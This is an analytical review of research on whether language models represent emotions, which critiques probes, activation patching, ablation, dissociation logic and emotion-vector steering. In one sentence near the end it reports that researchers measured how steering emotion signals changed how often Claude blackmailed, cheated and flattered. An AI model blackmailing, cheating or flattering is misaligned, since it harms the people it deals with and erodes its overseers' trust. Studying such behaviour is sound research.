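Every emotion appears in all six situations, which makes it easier to tell a representation of rage from a representation of financial betrayal. The moderate vignettes let researchers test whether a signal grows with intensity, although Keeman set the intensity by clinical judgement and wrote no neutral controls for them.

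Keeman checked the set with three existing programs. VADER adds up the positive and negative words in a text. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links about 14,000 English words to Plutchik's eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. The most sophisticated of the three is a small language model that other researchers had trained to label emotions in Reddit comments, and unlike the word lists it takes context into account. Keeman reports a rank statistic for each comparison between vignettes and controls. Dividing it by the number of possible pairs (192 × 192 = 36,864) gives the AUROC, which makes the three programs comparable with each other and with the probes:

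| Program | Vignettes compared with neutral controls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | More negative in overall sentiment | 0.69 |
| NRC Emotion Lexicon | 1.3% negative words, against 0.9% | 0.61 |
| Emotion classifier | Mean probability of emotion 0.44, against 0.24 | 0.73 |

So a simple sentiment lexicon still separates the sets to some extent. Keeman looked at which words were responsible and found 441 strongly positive or negative words from VADER's list in the vignettes and other keyword-free texts. None of them named an emotion. Common ones were "hand", "block" and "clean", and "death" and "died" appeared eight times each. He also found that VADER often got the direction wrong. For example, it scored the typical amazement vignette as negative and the typical rage vignette as slightly positive.

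Keeman takes this as evidence that no emotion vocabulary has leaked into the vignettes, and he seems to be right about words that name emotions. Emotion-related words from the NRC lexicon made up a slightly smaller share of the vignettes than of the controls, 6.0% against 7.1%. But a probe that only has to separate vignettes from controls can use any words that are more common in one set, whether or not they match the right emotion. "Death" in the medical stories and "withdrawal" in the financial ones are obvious candidates.

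Keeman puts particular weight on the classifier, which he thinks recovers emotion from context where the word lists fail. Its AUROC of 0.73 is only a little better than VADER's 0.69, so the contrast is weaker than his summary suggests. The classifier does score the moderate vignettes between the peak ones and the controls (0.29), as it should. It named the intended emotion in only 5.2% of the peak vignettes, compared with 82.5% of a set of keyword-rich texts. Keeman takes this as a further sign that the emotion lies in the situation rather than the vocabulary. It could also mean that some of the vignettes don't convey the intended emotion clearly, or that a classifier trained on Reddit comments, with seven labels for eight emotions, works poorly on this kind of fiction.

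### What is left when the emotion words are gone

Keeman says that an emotion keyword can't be what distinguishes a vignette from its control. This is true by construction if the stories follow the rules, but it doesn't show that emotion is what distinguishes them. In the college-fund story, the vignette and its control differ in whether the father has reason to be angry, but also in whether someone has committed a theft, whether money is missing, whether anything surprising has happened and whether the reader wants to know what comes next. The activations could encode any of these differences, and the probe would still score 1.000.

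Some of these things are arguably part of emotion. Appraisal theory, an influential account in psychology, holds that emotions arise from a person's evaluations of a situation, such as how pleasant it is and who is responsible for it. If so, a model that registers an unpleasant surprise and someone to blame for it has already computed much of what makes the father's situation one of anger. Keeman also defines affect reception broadly, as the detection of emotionally significant content, and a representation of high stakes might qualify. But if it does, the finding is only that models quickly register that something important has happened to someone, and readers are likely to take the word "emotion" to mean more than that.

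Researchers should be able to distinguish these, since crowd-enVENT includes ratings of exactly these evaluations. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) explains that the people who lived through the events rated them for suddenness, familiarity, predictability, pleasantness and urgency, among other things. Researchers could check whether the output of Keeman's probe rises with emotional intensity or just with suddenness. They could also keep the events and change what they mean. Suppose the father emptied the college fund himself, in six withdrawals, to pay for his daughter's first year at university. The zero balance and the withdrawal forms would remain, but he would have no reason to be angry with his brother.

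Keeman himself identifies some weak points of this kind. The loathing vignettes sometimes use dehumanising language, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", and such language may appear alongside disgust in the text models learn from. Stories of admiration and amazement may be more interesting than their controls, so a probe could be detecting interest instead of the emotion. He recommends checking whether results hold without these categories.

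### One author and no readers

Keeman wrote all the texts, and no panel of human readers rated them. In his first paper he gives several reasons to worry less about this, one being that the models detected the vignettes almost perfectly. That argument is circular, because the vignettes are supposed to test whether the models detect emotion. The models would have done just as well if the vignettes had differed from their controls mainly in suspense.

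Researchers who build collections of emotional texts have often asked readers to infer the writer's emotion. In *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (2019), one group of people described events in which they had felt a given emotion. A second group then read the descriptions with the emotion word left out and chose the emotion the writer had most likely felt. For the crowd-enVENT collection, five readers did the same for each of 1,200 descriptions and also rated their confidence.

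*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) reports that people reading crowd-enVENT texts agree with the writer's own label only about half the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Keeman's vignettes describe more extreme situations and are probably clearer. Human ratings may add little on whether a case as obvious as the college fund is emotional at all. They would be more useful for the vigilance and admiration stories, and for checking whether readers find the controls equally well written and interesting.

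### How much a perfect score can show

A probe on Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 weights and a constant, and Keeman's first experiment had only 192 texts. Fitting the probe exactly means solving one equation per text:

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activation for text i, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and yᵢ is 1 for a vignette and −1 for a control. With 192 equations and 2,049 unknowns, a solution almost always exists, and it would even if Keeman had assigned the labels at random.

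Keeman's figures come from cross-validation, which avoids this problem. He divided the texts into five parts of about 38 each, trained the probe on four and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test. If the labels had been assigned by coin toss, the average score on held-out texts would be close to 0.5. An AUROC of 1.000 means the probe detected something that the training and held-out vignettes share and the controls lack.

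The probe could be detecting the author's style. In the college-fund pair, the vignette has eight sentences and ends with three of five words each, while the control has six and ends with one of 24 words. One pair proves little, and short sentences are a natural way to write about shock. But if Keeman tends to write this way when a character is upset, sentence length alone could separate many of the texts. Holding out a fold wouldn't reveal this, because Keeman wrote the texts in every fold. The probe could succeed on new stories by Keeman without generalising to new cases of emotion.

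The way Keeman formed the folds may matter too. He kept the class proportions equal across folds but does not mention keeping related stories together, so a probe could be trained on three stories about rage over money and tested on the fourth. Separating a vignette from its control is less of a concern because the two share most of their content but have opposite labels, so a probe that memorised the content of one would tend to misclassify the other.

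The probes reach a perfect score after only 3 of 32 layers, which Keeman sees as a sign of a robust early process. But the distinction may well rest on vocabulary and sentence structure at that stage. Tak and colleagues found that early layers in Llama-3.2-1B attend mostly to syntax, and that simple probes for particular emotions improve until about the middle of the network.

Some of these doubts would be easy to settle. A researcher could train a classifier on word counts and sentence lengths from the same stories, using the same folds. Keeman's three programs all use word lists or training from elsewhere, so none of them did this. If the simple classifier scored 0.75, it would be hard to attribute the probe's perfect score to style, but a score of 0.98 would make the probe's result much less interesting. A researcher could also apply the finished probe to descriptions of emotional and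 neutral events by other writers. Such texts already exist in crowd-enVENT, which has 500 neutral descriptions.

### Was this the first such test?

Keeman overstated the case in March 2026 by writing that every existing study had used texts with explicit emotion words. Tak and colleagues had used the full crowd-enVENT collection, which includes descriptions such as "A housemate came at me with a knife", from a writer who reported fear. Keeman chose 80 descriptions that do contain emotion words, so his keyword-rich set doesn't represent the whole collection. But Tak and colleagues did not set out to test the confound. They analysed only descriptions that the model had labelled correctly, which probably favours the ones that name the emotion, and they had no matched neutral controls.

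*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) is a more complicated case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write 480 short event descriptions and told it not to use explicit emotion words. The descriptions cover 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. In one, someone submits a report and the manager praises it, notes it or asks for it again. This looks like the control Keeman called for five months later.

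But Wang and colleagues were studying how models express emotion, so they also told the model which emotion to express. For each event they ran the model six times with instructions such as "Always reply in anger", changing only the emotion. They then subtracted the average over the six runs, which removes whatever the runs have in common, including the event. This leaves the effect of the instruction, which contains the emotion's name. Only the events are free of emotion words, though a lay summary of *Do LLMs “Feel”?* for a 2026 conference describes all the input texts that way and attributes any difference between runs to the emotion mechanism itself. The six emotions were already perfectly separable at layer 0, where the model has computed little beyond which word it was given, which suggests that the separation there comes from the emotion's name.

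Wang and colleagues had a separate reason to think their directions represented more than an emotion's name. Adding the directions to the model's activations made it write emotionally without any instruction. That result concerns how a model produces emotional text, but it doesn't show whether the model can recognise anger in a situation that nobody has labelled. Keeman's claim therefore holds in a narrower form: his seems to be the first study of a model's activations to compare stories without emotion words with closely matched neutral versions.

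### Changing only a number

In April 2026, shortly after Keeman's first paper, Sofroniew and colleagues published two tests that approach the confound differently. Their emotion vectors came from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about characters with a given emotion. They told Claude never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the feeling through means such as behaviour, dialogue and bodily sensations, although Keeman lists synthetic emotion stories like these among the materials that name the target emotion. These rules are looser than Keeman's because they allow characters to have thoughts and inner reactions, and the stories have no matched neutral versions. But unless Claude often ignored the instruction, the vectors did not come from texts full of words for the target emotion.

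For the first test, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages from a user, each meant to suggest one emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog of fourteen years died that morning, and in another, the user has lost a job and received an eviction notice. They compared the activation just before Claude's reply with the vectors for all 12 emotions, and the intended emotion generally stood out. But some of the messages contain strong hints. The one for guilt includes "I feel terrible", and the one for anger ends with the user wanting to scream. With 12 messages and no neutral versions, the test is best seen as a check that the vectors behave sensibly.

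The second test is more informative. Sofroniew and colleagues used the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the dose. They report that as the dose rose to dangerous levels, activation of the "afraid" vector increased and activation of the "calm" vector fell. Since the rest of the sentence stayed the same, neither emotion vocabulary nor the author's habits can explain the change. This suggests that the model connects the number with what it has learned about the drug. A vector that simply followed the size of the number would produce the same curve for this sentence, but the researchers also tested sentences in which other quantities vary, which helps rule out that explanation.

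Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated both tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, after generating a new set of about 205,000 stories. The intended emotion had the strongest match in 9 of the 12 messages, compared with about one expected by chance. For the number test, Hong used six sentences and tracked four emotions in each. The activations moved in the expected direction in 19 of 24 cases, compared with 12 expected by chance. The trend was strong in 20 cases, so at least one strong trend went the wrong way. The effect therefore also occurs outside Claude, though it is less consistent than the Tylenol example alone suggests.

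These results make it hard to argue that models respond only to the names of emotions. They are less helpful for distinguishing an emotion from the events that usually cause it. The user who took the Tylenol mentions back pain but not fear, so the "afraid" vector may reflect the danger itself, or the alarm that Claude is about to express in its reply. Fear and danger usually occur together in stories, but not always. Someone with a phobia of moths can be terrified while safe, and a toddler on a window ledge can be calm while in danger. If the vector is active for the person with the phobia but not for the toddler, it represents the character's fear. The opposite result would suggest that the vector represents danger and that researchers have mislabeled it as an emotion.

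## Are detecting and naming an emotion separate processes?

The evidence so far suggests that models respond to more than the names of emotions. Keeman also concludes from the same experiment that a model uses one mechanism to detect that something emotional is happening (affect reception) and another to identify the emotion (emotion categorization). His main reason is that removing the emotion words made the category harder to read from the activations but left detection perfect. Psychologists call this pattern a dissociation, and they have argued for decades about what it can show.

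### Single and double dissociations

Some patients with brain damage show a similar pattern. Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss*, studied three people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. The patients sorted photographs of scowling, pouting, wide-eyed, wrinkle-nosed, smiling and neutral faces into as many piles as they liked. They told pleasant faces from unpleasant ones but did not separate anger, fear, disgust and sadness. Further tasks, such as sorting the photographs by person, ruled out poor eyesight and confusion about the instructions as explanations.

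This is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. It suggests that people need knowledge of emotion concepts to tell anger from fear. It doesn't show that they perceive pleasantness by a separate process, because telling a smile from a scowl may be easier than telling anger from fear. Similarly, someone with mild hearing loss can follow a conversation in a quiet kitchen but not in a noisy bar, even though they use the same hearing system in both places.

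Neuropsychologists therefore look for other patients with the opposite pattern. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. If understanding were simply the harder task, nobody should lose speech and keep understanding. Lindquist and colleagues had no such comparison group because, they explain, it was difficult to find patients with another form of dementia whose sorting would complete a double dissociation.

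*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves why the opposite pattern is informative. Suppose that scores on two tasks, A and B, both depend on a single resource r, and that having more of it never lowers either score:

A = f(r) and B = g(r)

If tasks A and B both depend on a single resource and Ann scores higher than Bob on A, she must have more of that resource, so she can't score lower than him on B. If she does score lower on B, the scores depend on more than one thing.

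Two patients can appear to show a double dissociation when they differ only in how much attention they have left. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) describes this problem, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice identified. Suppose copying a drawing gets worse in proportion to lost attention, while reading aloud barely suffers until about 30% of attention is gone and then deteriorates quickly. Ann, who has lost 25% of her attention, might score 75 on drawing and 98 on reading. Bob, who has lost 70%, might score 30 on drawing and 10 on reading. Ann does better on reading than on drawing and Bob does the reverse, which looks like a double dissociation even though Ann outscores Bob on both tasks.

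A single cause can produce even a real crossover if increasing it helps one task and hurts the other. For example, fast readers finish more pages and slow readers catch more typing errors, though the two groups may differ only in speed. *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) therefore proposed a stricter test, reversed association. Researchers compare at least three conditions and look for two scores that rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. No single quantity can produce this pattern if its effect on each task always runs in the same direction. Kadlec and van Rooij agree that the pattern is enough to infer at least two processes.

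Even a double dissociation between detecting and naming emotions wouldn't show that a language model has a component for either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip from an early Atari games console and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time to see which of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the rest stopped only one game. If one transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and another is necessary for the reverse, the pair forms a textbook double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because the chip has no part devoted to Donkey Kong. Its transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and the games happen to need different ones. Ablating parts of a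 language model could mislead in the same way.

### The cost of removing emotion words

Keeman trained probes to sort texts into eight emotions, using either the 80 texts with emotion words or the 96 keyword-free vignettes. These are the AUROCs at each model's best layer:

| Model | With emotion words | Without | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, post-trained | 0.999 | 0.933 | 6.6 |
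| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, post-trained | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.1 |

The drop is 4.6 to 6.6 points in the models with about 1 billion parameters and 1.1 to 1.9 points in those with 8 or 9 billion. Keeman compares the scores with a chance level of 12.5%, which is the accuracy of guessing among eight equally common emotions. But the scores are AUROCs, for which chance is 0.5 regardless of the number of emotions. The mistake exaggerates the models' margin over chance but doesn't change the drops, and all six models still score far above 0.5.

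The drops are also fairly uncertain in the larger models. For the base Llama-3-8B, Keeman's 95% confidence interval for the AUROC without keywords runs from 0.972 to 1.003, which includes a perfect score of 1 and impossible values above it.

A more basic problem is that detection is the easier task. A detection probe only has to tell vignettes from neutral controls and learns from about 77 examples of each, while a category probe has to tell eight emotions apart with nine or ten examples of each. Detection scored 1.000 without keywords, which is the highest possible score, so the result can't show whether removing them made the task harder. Reading aloud in Shallice's example has the same problem, because the score stays high while the underlying ability declines.

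The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of keywords. The keyword-rich texts aren't controlled for topic, so a probe may use the topic to identify the emotion. Topic would help less on the vignettes, where each emotion covers three topics. A better test would use the same vignettes twice, once as written and once with an added sentence naming the emotion.

A single process could explain all of these scores. Suppose a model builds a description of a story's events layer by layer. The fact that a man has lost something important is enough to distinguish his story from its control, but telling whether he is grieving or furious also requires information about who, if anyone, is to blame. A detection probe would then reach its ceiling at an earlier layer than a naming probe and perform better without keywords, even though both probes read the same description at different stages.

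### Does detection come first?

Keeman also relies on timing, since detection reaches its ceiling in the early layers and categories become easiest to read in later ones. He compares this to the human brain, where a fast, crude route is thought to flag important events before a slower one identifies them, but he stresses that this is only an analogy.

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, give a reason to doubt that the early signal is emotional. They ran 9,870 descriptions of emotional events through three models and used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active at each layer. Features for grammar and formatting appeared first, then those for topics and situations, then those for emotions. Shu and colleagues suggest that probes succeed in the middle layers by detecting situations that usually accompany an emotion. If so, Keeman's even earlier signal may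 represent a situation such as "a relative has died".

However, they looked only at the last token of a prompt that asks for the emotion, and counted a feature as emotional if its automatically generated description mentioned emotional states or emotion words. Such features could appear late just because the model is about to name an emotion.

Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, found signs that categories can appear early too. Following Sofroniew and colleagues' method, he extracted vectors for 171 emotions from three sizes of Gemma 2 and checked which output tokens each vector favoured. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the name of the typical emotion was already among its vector's top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens after the first layer. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it entered the top 10,000 only halfway through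 the network. Each vector is an average over about 1,200 stories, so the early signal may come from vocabulary that tends to accompany an emotion. But such vocabulary could also explain early detection, and the result makes it harder to claim that models in general detect an emotion before categorizing it.

### Where the answer forms

Tak and colleagues, whose study Keeman set out to replicate, have better evidence on how a model arrives at the name of an emotion. They had ten post-trained models choose among 13 labels, including "neutral". For pairs of texts with different labels, they copied activations at the last token from one text's run into the other's, usually across five neighbouring layers at once. They counted this as successful only if the model then gave the label of the text the activations came from, so a switch from sadness to guilt didn't count if that text was about anger.

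In Llama-3.2-1B, copying the output of the attention blocks worked best around layers 9 to 11 of 16, and copying feed-forward output worked best slightly later. Copying the full activation had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 on it usually transferred the label. Ablating attention at layer 10 sharply reduced accuracy, whereas ablating it in later layers made little difference. Tak and colleagues conclude that attention in the middle layers gathers emotional information from the story and brings it to the position where the model answers. A control task with a similar form but about syntax depended mostly on the final layers, which makes it less likely that the middle layers are simply needed for every task.

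Keeman's replication confirms that probes can read the emotion from texts with emotion words, with scores of 0.999 or 1.000 in every model. It is weaker evidence of where this happens. The best layer ranged from about halfway through the network to the last one, but the choice of best layer is nearly arbitrary when scores are this close to perfect.

Tak and colleagues also tested whether the model names emotions by way of appraisals, the evaluations that appraisal theory treats as the source of emotions. They trained probes to predict how the writers had rated each event, for example on pleasantness or on how far someone else was responsible. They then removed from each probe's direction whatever the other appraisal directions could account for, and added the remainder to the activation:

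new activation = old activation + β × (unique appraisal direction, scaled to length 1)

A positive β strengthens the appraisal and a negative β weakens it. At layer 9 of Llama-3.2-1B, strengthening "someone else is responsible" made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it made the model answer "guilt" more often. Strengthening pleasantness led to more "joy" and "pride" answers. The same changes gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones.

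Another result is hard to interpret because Tak and colleagues report it inconsistently. They strengthened pleasantness and other people's responsibility together. According to their main text, this increased pride but not joy, but according to the caption of the corresponding graph, it increased joy. Appraisal theory predicts more joy, not more pride, since people usually feel proud of what they did themselves. Tak and colleagues also acknowledge that the appraisal directions may only correlate with emotions in the model, or that the causal relation may run the other way.

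These interventions suggest another alternative to separate mechanisms for detection and naming: a model could compute one set of appraisals and use it for both. It would treat a very unpleasant event as emotional, and choose between guilt and anger based on who caused the event. Steering the model's appraisal of responsibility might then change which emotion it names without affecting whether it treats the story as emotional, because detection would depend on unpleasantness instead.

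### What the patching test transferred

Keeman's causal evidence comes from patching between texts with and without emotion words. The procedure for a grief vignette goes roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a keyword-rich text, about either grief or another emotion such as rage, and save the activation at the colon after "Answer".
2. Run the model on the grief vignette up to the same layer and position.
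3. Replace the vignette's activation there with the saved one and let the model finish.
4. Record which emotion it names.

Keeman used eight pairs with the same emotion and 17 with different emotions. In the three models for which he gives a table, patching at the best layer succeeded for 87.5% of same-emotion pairs and 100% of different-emotion pairs. He finds it surprising that a mismatched emotion worked better and concludes that the patch carries only a signal that the text is emotionally important. He argues that, with this signal, the model correctly identifies the vignette's emotion on its own.

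This conclusion doesn't fit Keeman's stated scoring rule. He defines success as a prediction that "shifts toward the source emotion", which here means the emotion of the keyword-rich text, so a rage patch succeeds on a grief vignette when it moves the answer towards rage. A success rate of 100% would then mean that the patch transferred the emotion category every time, which is the opposite of Keeman's conclusion. That result would also match what Tak and colleagues found when they copied full activations from the middle layers onward.

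His conclusion would make more sense if success meant naming the vignette's own emotion, but he gives no such rule for this condition. Even then, he would need to show how often the model named that emotion without the patch. If it already answered "grief" for all 17 vignettes, a score of 100% would show only that the patch didn't lower the score.

The two rates also differ by only one failure, since 87.5% is seven successes out of eight. A single failure placed at random among the 25 pairs would fall among the eight same-emotion pairs 32% of the time (8/25). All three models show the same difference, but one awkward pair of texts could cause that. Choosing the best layer for each condition also raises the scores, especially with so few pairs.

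A clearer test would use vignettes that the model gets wrong. Suppose it mistakes a grief vignette for terror, and the researcher patches in an activation from a text about rage. If the patch carries a category, the model's answer should change to "rage". If it carries only emotional importance, and Keeman is right about the effect of this, the answer should change to "grief". If the patch does nothing, the answer should remain "terror". Patching in an activation from a vivid but emotionally neutral text would show whether the source text needs to be emotional.

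### What ablation damaged

Keeman also disabled one block at a time and called a layer critical if accuracy fell by more than 20%. The number of critical layers was:

| Model | Attention, with keywords | Attention, without | Feed-forward, with keywords | Feed-forward, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, post-trained | 1 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
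| Llama-3-8B, base | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, post-trained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For the post-trained Llama-3.2-1B, Keeman's text also gives the number of critical attention layers without keywords as 13 instead of 12, which doesn't affect the argument. In the same model, disabling attention at layer 9 reduced accuracy by 52.5% with keywords and 91.7% without.

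The results suggest that small models name emotions less reliably without keywords, and that disabling almost any layer therefore disrupts their answers. They don't directly show whether detection and naming are separate, because accuracy in both conditions measures naming. To support his claim, Keeman would need to compare how disabling a layer affects detection and naming, but he doesn't report the effect on detection.

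The counts may also reflect how hard the task is. If a model only slightly favours "grief" over "terror", a small disturbance will change its answer, but a larger one is needed when the text contains the word "devastated". When 12 or 14 of a model's 16 layers count as critical, the ablations may also be damaging the model in general. Keeman got a similar pattern when he replaced the outputs with noise instead of zeros, but noise damages a model too. A control task like Tak and colleagues' would help show whether the damage was specific to emotion.

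The low counts in larger models may only mean that several layers do the same job, so the model can lose any one of them.

### How the activations group texts

Keeman also asked whether stories about the same emotion lie close together in activation space. One of his measures, the silhouette score, compares a text's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

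| Model | Grouped by emotion | Grouped by text set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, post-trained | 0.040 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 0.042 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-2-9B, post-trained | 0.038 | 0.133 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.089 | 0.072 |

In four of the six models, texts grouped more strongly by source (the keyword-rich set or the vignettes) than by emotion. Keeman attributes this to the presence of keywords, though the sets also differ in style, authorship and subject matter. All the scores are low, so neither grouping is strong. The results are consistent with the high probe scores, because a probe can pick out one direction that distinguishes emotions even if most of the variation between texts has other causes.

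Keeman then tested whether vignettes about the same emotion are more alike than vignettes about different emotions, even when their topics differ. He ran 48 tests, one for each of eight emotions in each of six models, and none remained significant after he corrected for the number of tests. The two lowest uncorrected p-values were both for grief, at 0.004 in the base Gemma and 0.006 in the post-trained Llama-3-8B. If the 48 tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.01 about 38% of the time, and two or more about 8% of the time. Keeman reasonably treats the grief results as a lead to follow up. The negative results are also weak evidence, because he had too few vignettes to detect effects of the size he observed.

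Keido Labs has since announced ongoing work, under the title "Orthogonal Subspaces", which finds that detection and categorization occupy perpendicular directions in the residual stream. This sounds like evidence for separate mechanisms, but a model with no detection mechanism could show it too. Suppose a model has only two emotional features, one for rage and one for grief, and represents each text by a pair of numbers:

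neutral = (0, 0), rage = (1, 0), grief = (0, 1)

Suppose neutral text is at (0, 0), rage at (1, 0) and grief at (0, 1). The average emotional text is then at (½, ½), so the direction from neutral to emotional is (½, ½). The direction from rage to grief is (−1, 1). The dot product of the two directions is −½ + ½ = 0, so they are perpendicular. The same holds for eight emotions of equal strength if each has its own feature, perpendicular to the others. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. To show that detecting and naming an emotion use separate mechanisms, researchers would need to change one of the directions and test which ability gets worse.

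### Base and post-trained models

Base models already represent emotion categories, and their keyword-free scores are slightly higher than those of the post-trained versions. This fits the Persona Selection Model, in which post-training draws on representations of characters that the language model learned earlier. Keeman adds that post-training reorganises these representations so that texts group by emotion instead of surface features.

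His evidence for the reorganisation comes from Llama-3-8B. After post-training, its emotion silhouette rose from 0.044 to 0.091 and its text-set silhouette fell from 0.117 to 0.066. The extra similarity between texts about the same emotion from different sets also rose, from 0.001 to 0.107. But Llama-3.2-1B hardly changed, and Gemma-2-9B changed in the opposite direction: its emotion silhouette fell from 0.089 to 0.038. Keeman suggests that different model families may arrive at the same organisation by different routes. Since only one of the three models supports the claim and one contradicts it, it seems at least as likely that post-training has no consistent effect on the emotion silhouette.

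Hollowell's study includes the same Gemma models and many more stories. He set thresholds in advance for how large a change would count, and at the layer chosen for the main analysis, post-training changed every registered measure by less than its threshold. In the 9-billion-parameter models, for example, the correlation between the main axis of the emotion vectors and human ratings of pleasantness was 0.715 before post-training and 0.777 after. The similarities between pairs of emotions were also nearly the same before and after.

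This makes a large reorganisation in Gemma less plausible but doesn't rule it out. Hollowell averaged over many stories, which removes most differences between individual texts, whereas Keeman measured individual texts at the point where the model answers. Post-training may affect how a model prepares an answer without changing how it represents the emotions in a story. Hollowell tested no Llama models, so the Llama-3-8B result still needs to be replicated.

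### What would count as a double dissociation

A true double dissociation would need two interventions on the same model with opposite effects. After one of them, the model could no longer tell emotional stories from neutral ones but could still choose correctly between grief and rage when forced to pick. After the other, it could still detect emotional stories but would guess between grief and rage. If both tasks had two options and the unaltered model scored about 90% on each, the result might look like this:

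| | Emotional or neutral? | Grief or rage? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 90% | 90% |
| Detection disrupted | 55% | 88% |
| Naming disrupted | 88% | 55% |

Difficulty alone can't explain this pattern, because the model can still do each task after the intervention that disrupts the other. The unaltered model should also score below 100% on both tasks, since an intervention could do some damage without lowering a perfect score. Researchers could make detection harder by using stories with milder emotions and matched controls, and could train both probes on the same number of examples.

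However, Keeman's theory may not predict this result. He defines categorization as assigning *detected* affect to a category, which suggests that naming depends on detection. If so, disrupting detection should also disrupt naming, and the model would never show the result in the table's second row, even if the two mechanisms were distinct. But his comparison with parallel routes in the brain suggests that naming could survive if detection were disrupted. He would need to say which arrangement he means before anyone could test it.

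Keido Labs has announced a version of Gemma with its emotion-detection circuits suppressed, which might help test whether the two processes are separate. It is called Alexithymic Gemma, after alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. If the model does not detect that the man in the college-fund story has any reason to be upset, but still picks "rage" over "grief" when forced to choose, that would supply the half of the double dissociation that is hardest to explain by a difference in difficulty between the two tasks.

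## Does changing an emotion signal change behaviour?

Alexithymic Gemma is an attempt to remove an emotion signal from a model. Sofroniew and colleagues instead turned such signals up and down in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured the effect on its choices and on how often it blackmailed, cheated and flattered. Their study is the main reason to think models use their representations of emotion, and most later work on the question starts from their method.

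### Making an emotion vector

The method has five steps:

1. List 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. Have Claude write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all.
3. Run the stories through Claude and average the activations over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. Average over the 1,200 stories for an emotion, then subtract the average over all emotions. Every emotion has the same topics, so this should remove most of what belongs to the topics.
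5. Remove whatever also varies in unemotional text.

For the last step, the researchers ran neutral dialogues through Claude and found the directions along which those activations varied most. They kept enough directions to cover half the variance, and deleted from each emotion vector the part that lay along them:

v = u − (u · p₁)p₁ − (u · p₂)p₂ − …

Here u is the vector from step 4, and each p is a neutral direction scaled to length 1. Suppose neutral dialogues differ mainly in whether they contain computer code, and the angry stories happen to lie slightly towards the prose end. The subtraction removes this code-versus-prose component from the "angry" vector.

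The main axis along which the vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (valence), and the second at 0.66 with ratings of how intense or activated it is (arousal). Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for the same arrangement in two open models, using nine stories per emotion. At the best layer, the correlation with valence reached 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, but it was near zero in the first half of Apertus's layers, and in Gemma it peaked early and then fell sharply. The correlation with arousal was at most 0.21 in both models when Apertus wrote the stories, but above 0.40 in both when Gemma wrote them. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found an arrangement by valence and arousal in three more open models.

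So the arrangement isn't peculiar to Claude. But Sofroniew and colleagues don't find it surprising, since a much simpler program that represents only the meanings of words might show it too. Van der Ben and colleagues did no steering, so their replication doesn't show whether the vectors have any effect in those models.

### Choosing between activities

The first test of whether emotion signals have any effect in Claude looked at its preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, such as being trusted with something important, formatting data into tables, and helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. They used its answers to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Being trusted scored 2465, formatting data 1374, and the fraud 583.

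They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were on the words describing it. Activities that activated "blissful" tended to have higher scores (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74). Part of these correlations comes from the gap between harmful requests and everything else. Without the 16 activities that the researchers classed as misaligned or unsafe, the correlation for "blissful" drops to about 0.49 (calculated from their published table). Some of the remaining activities don't fit the pattern. For example, "Work on something you find genuinely boring" activated "blissful" more than solving mathematical proofs did, although Claude much preferred the proofs.

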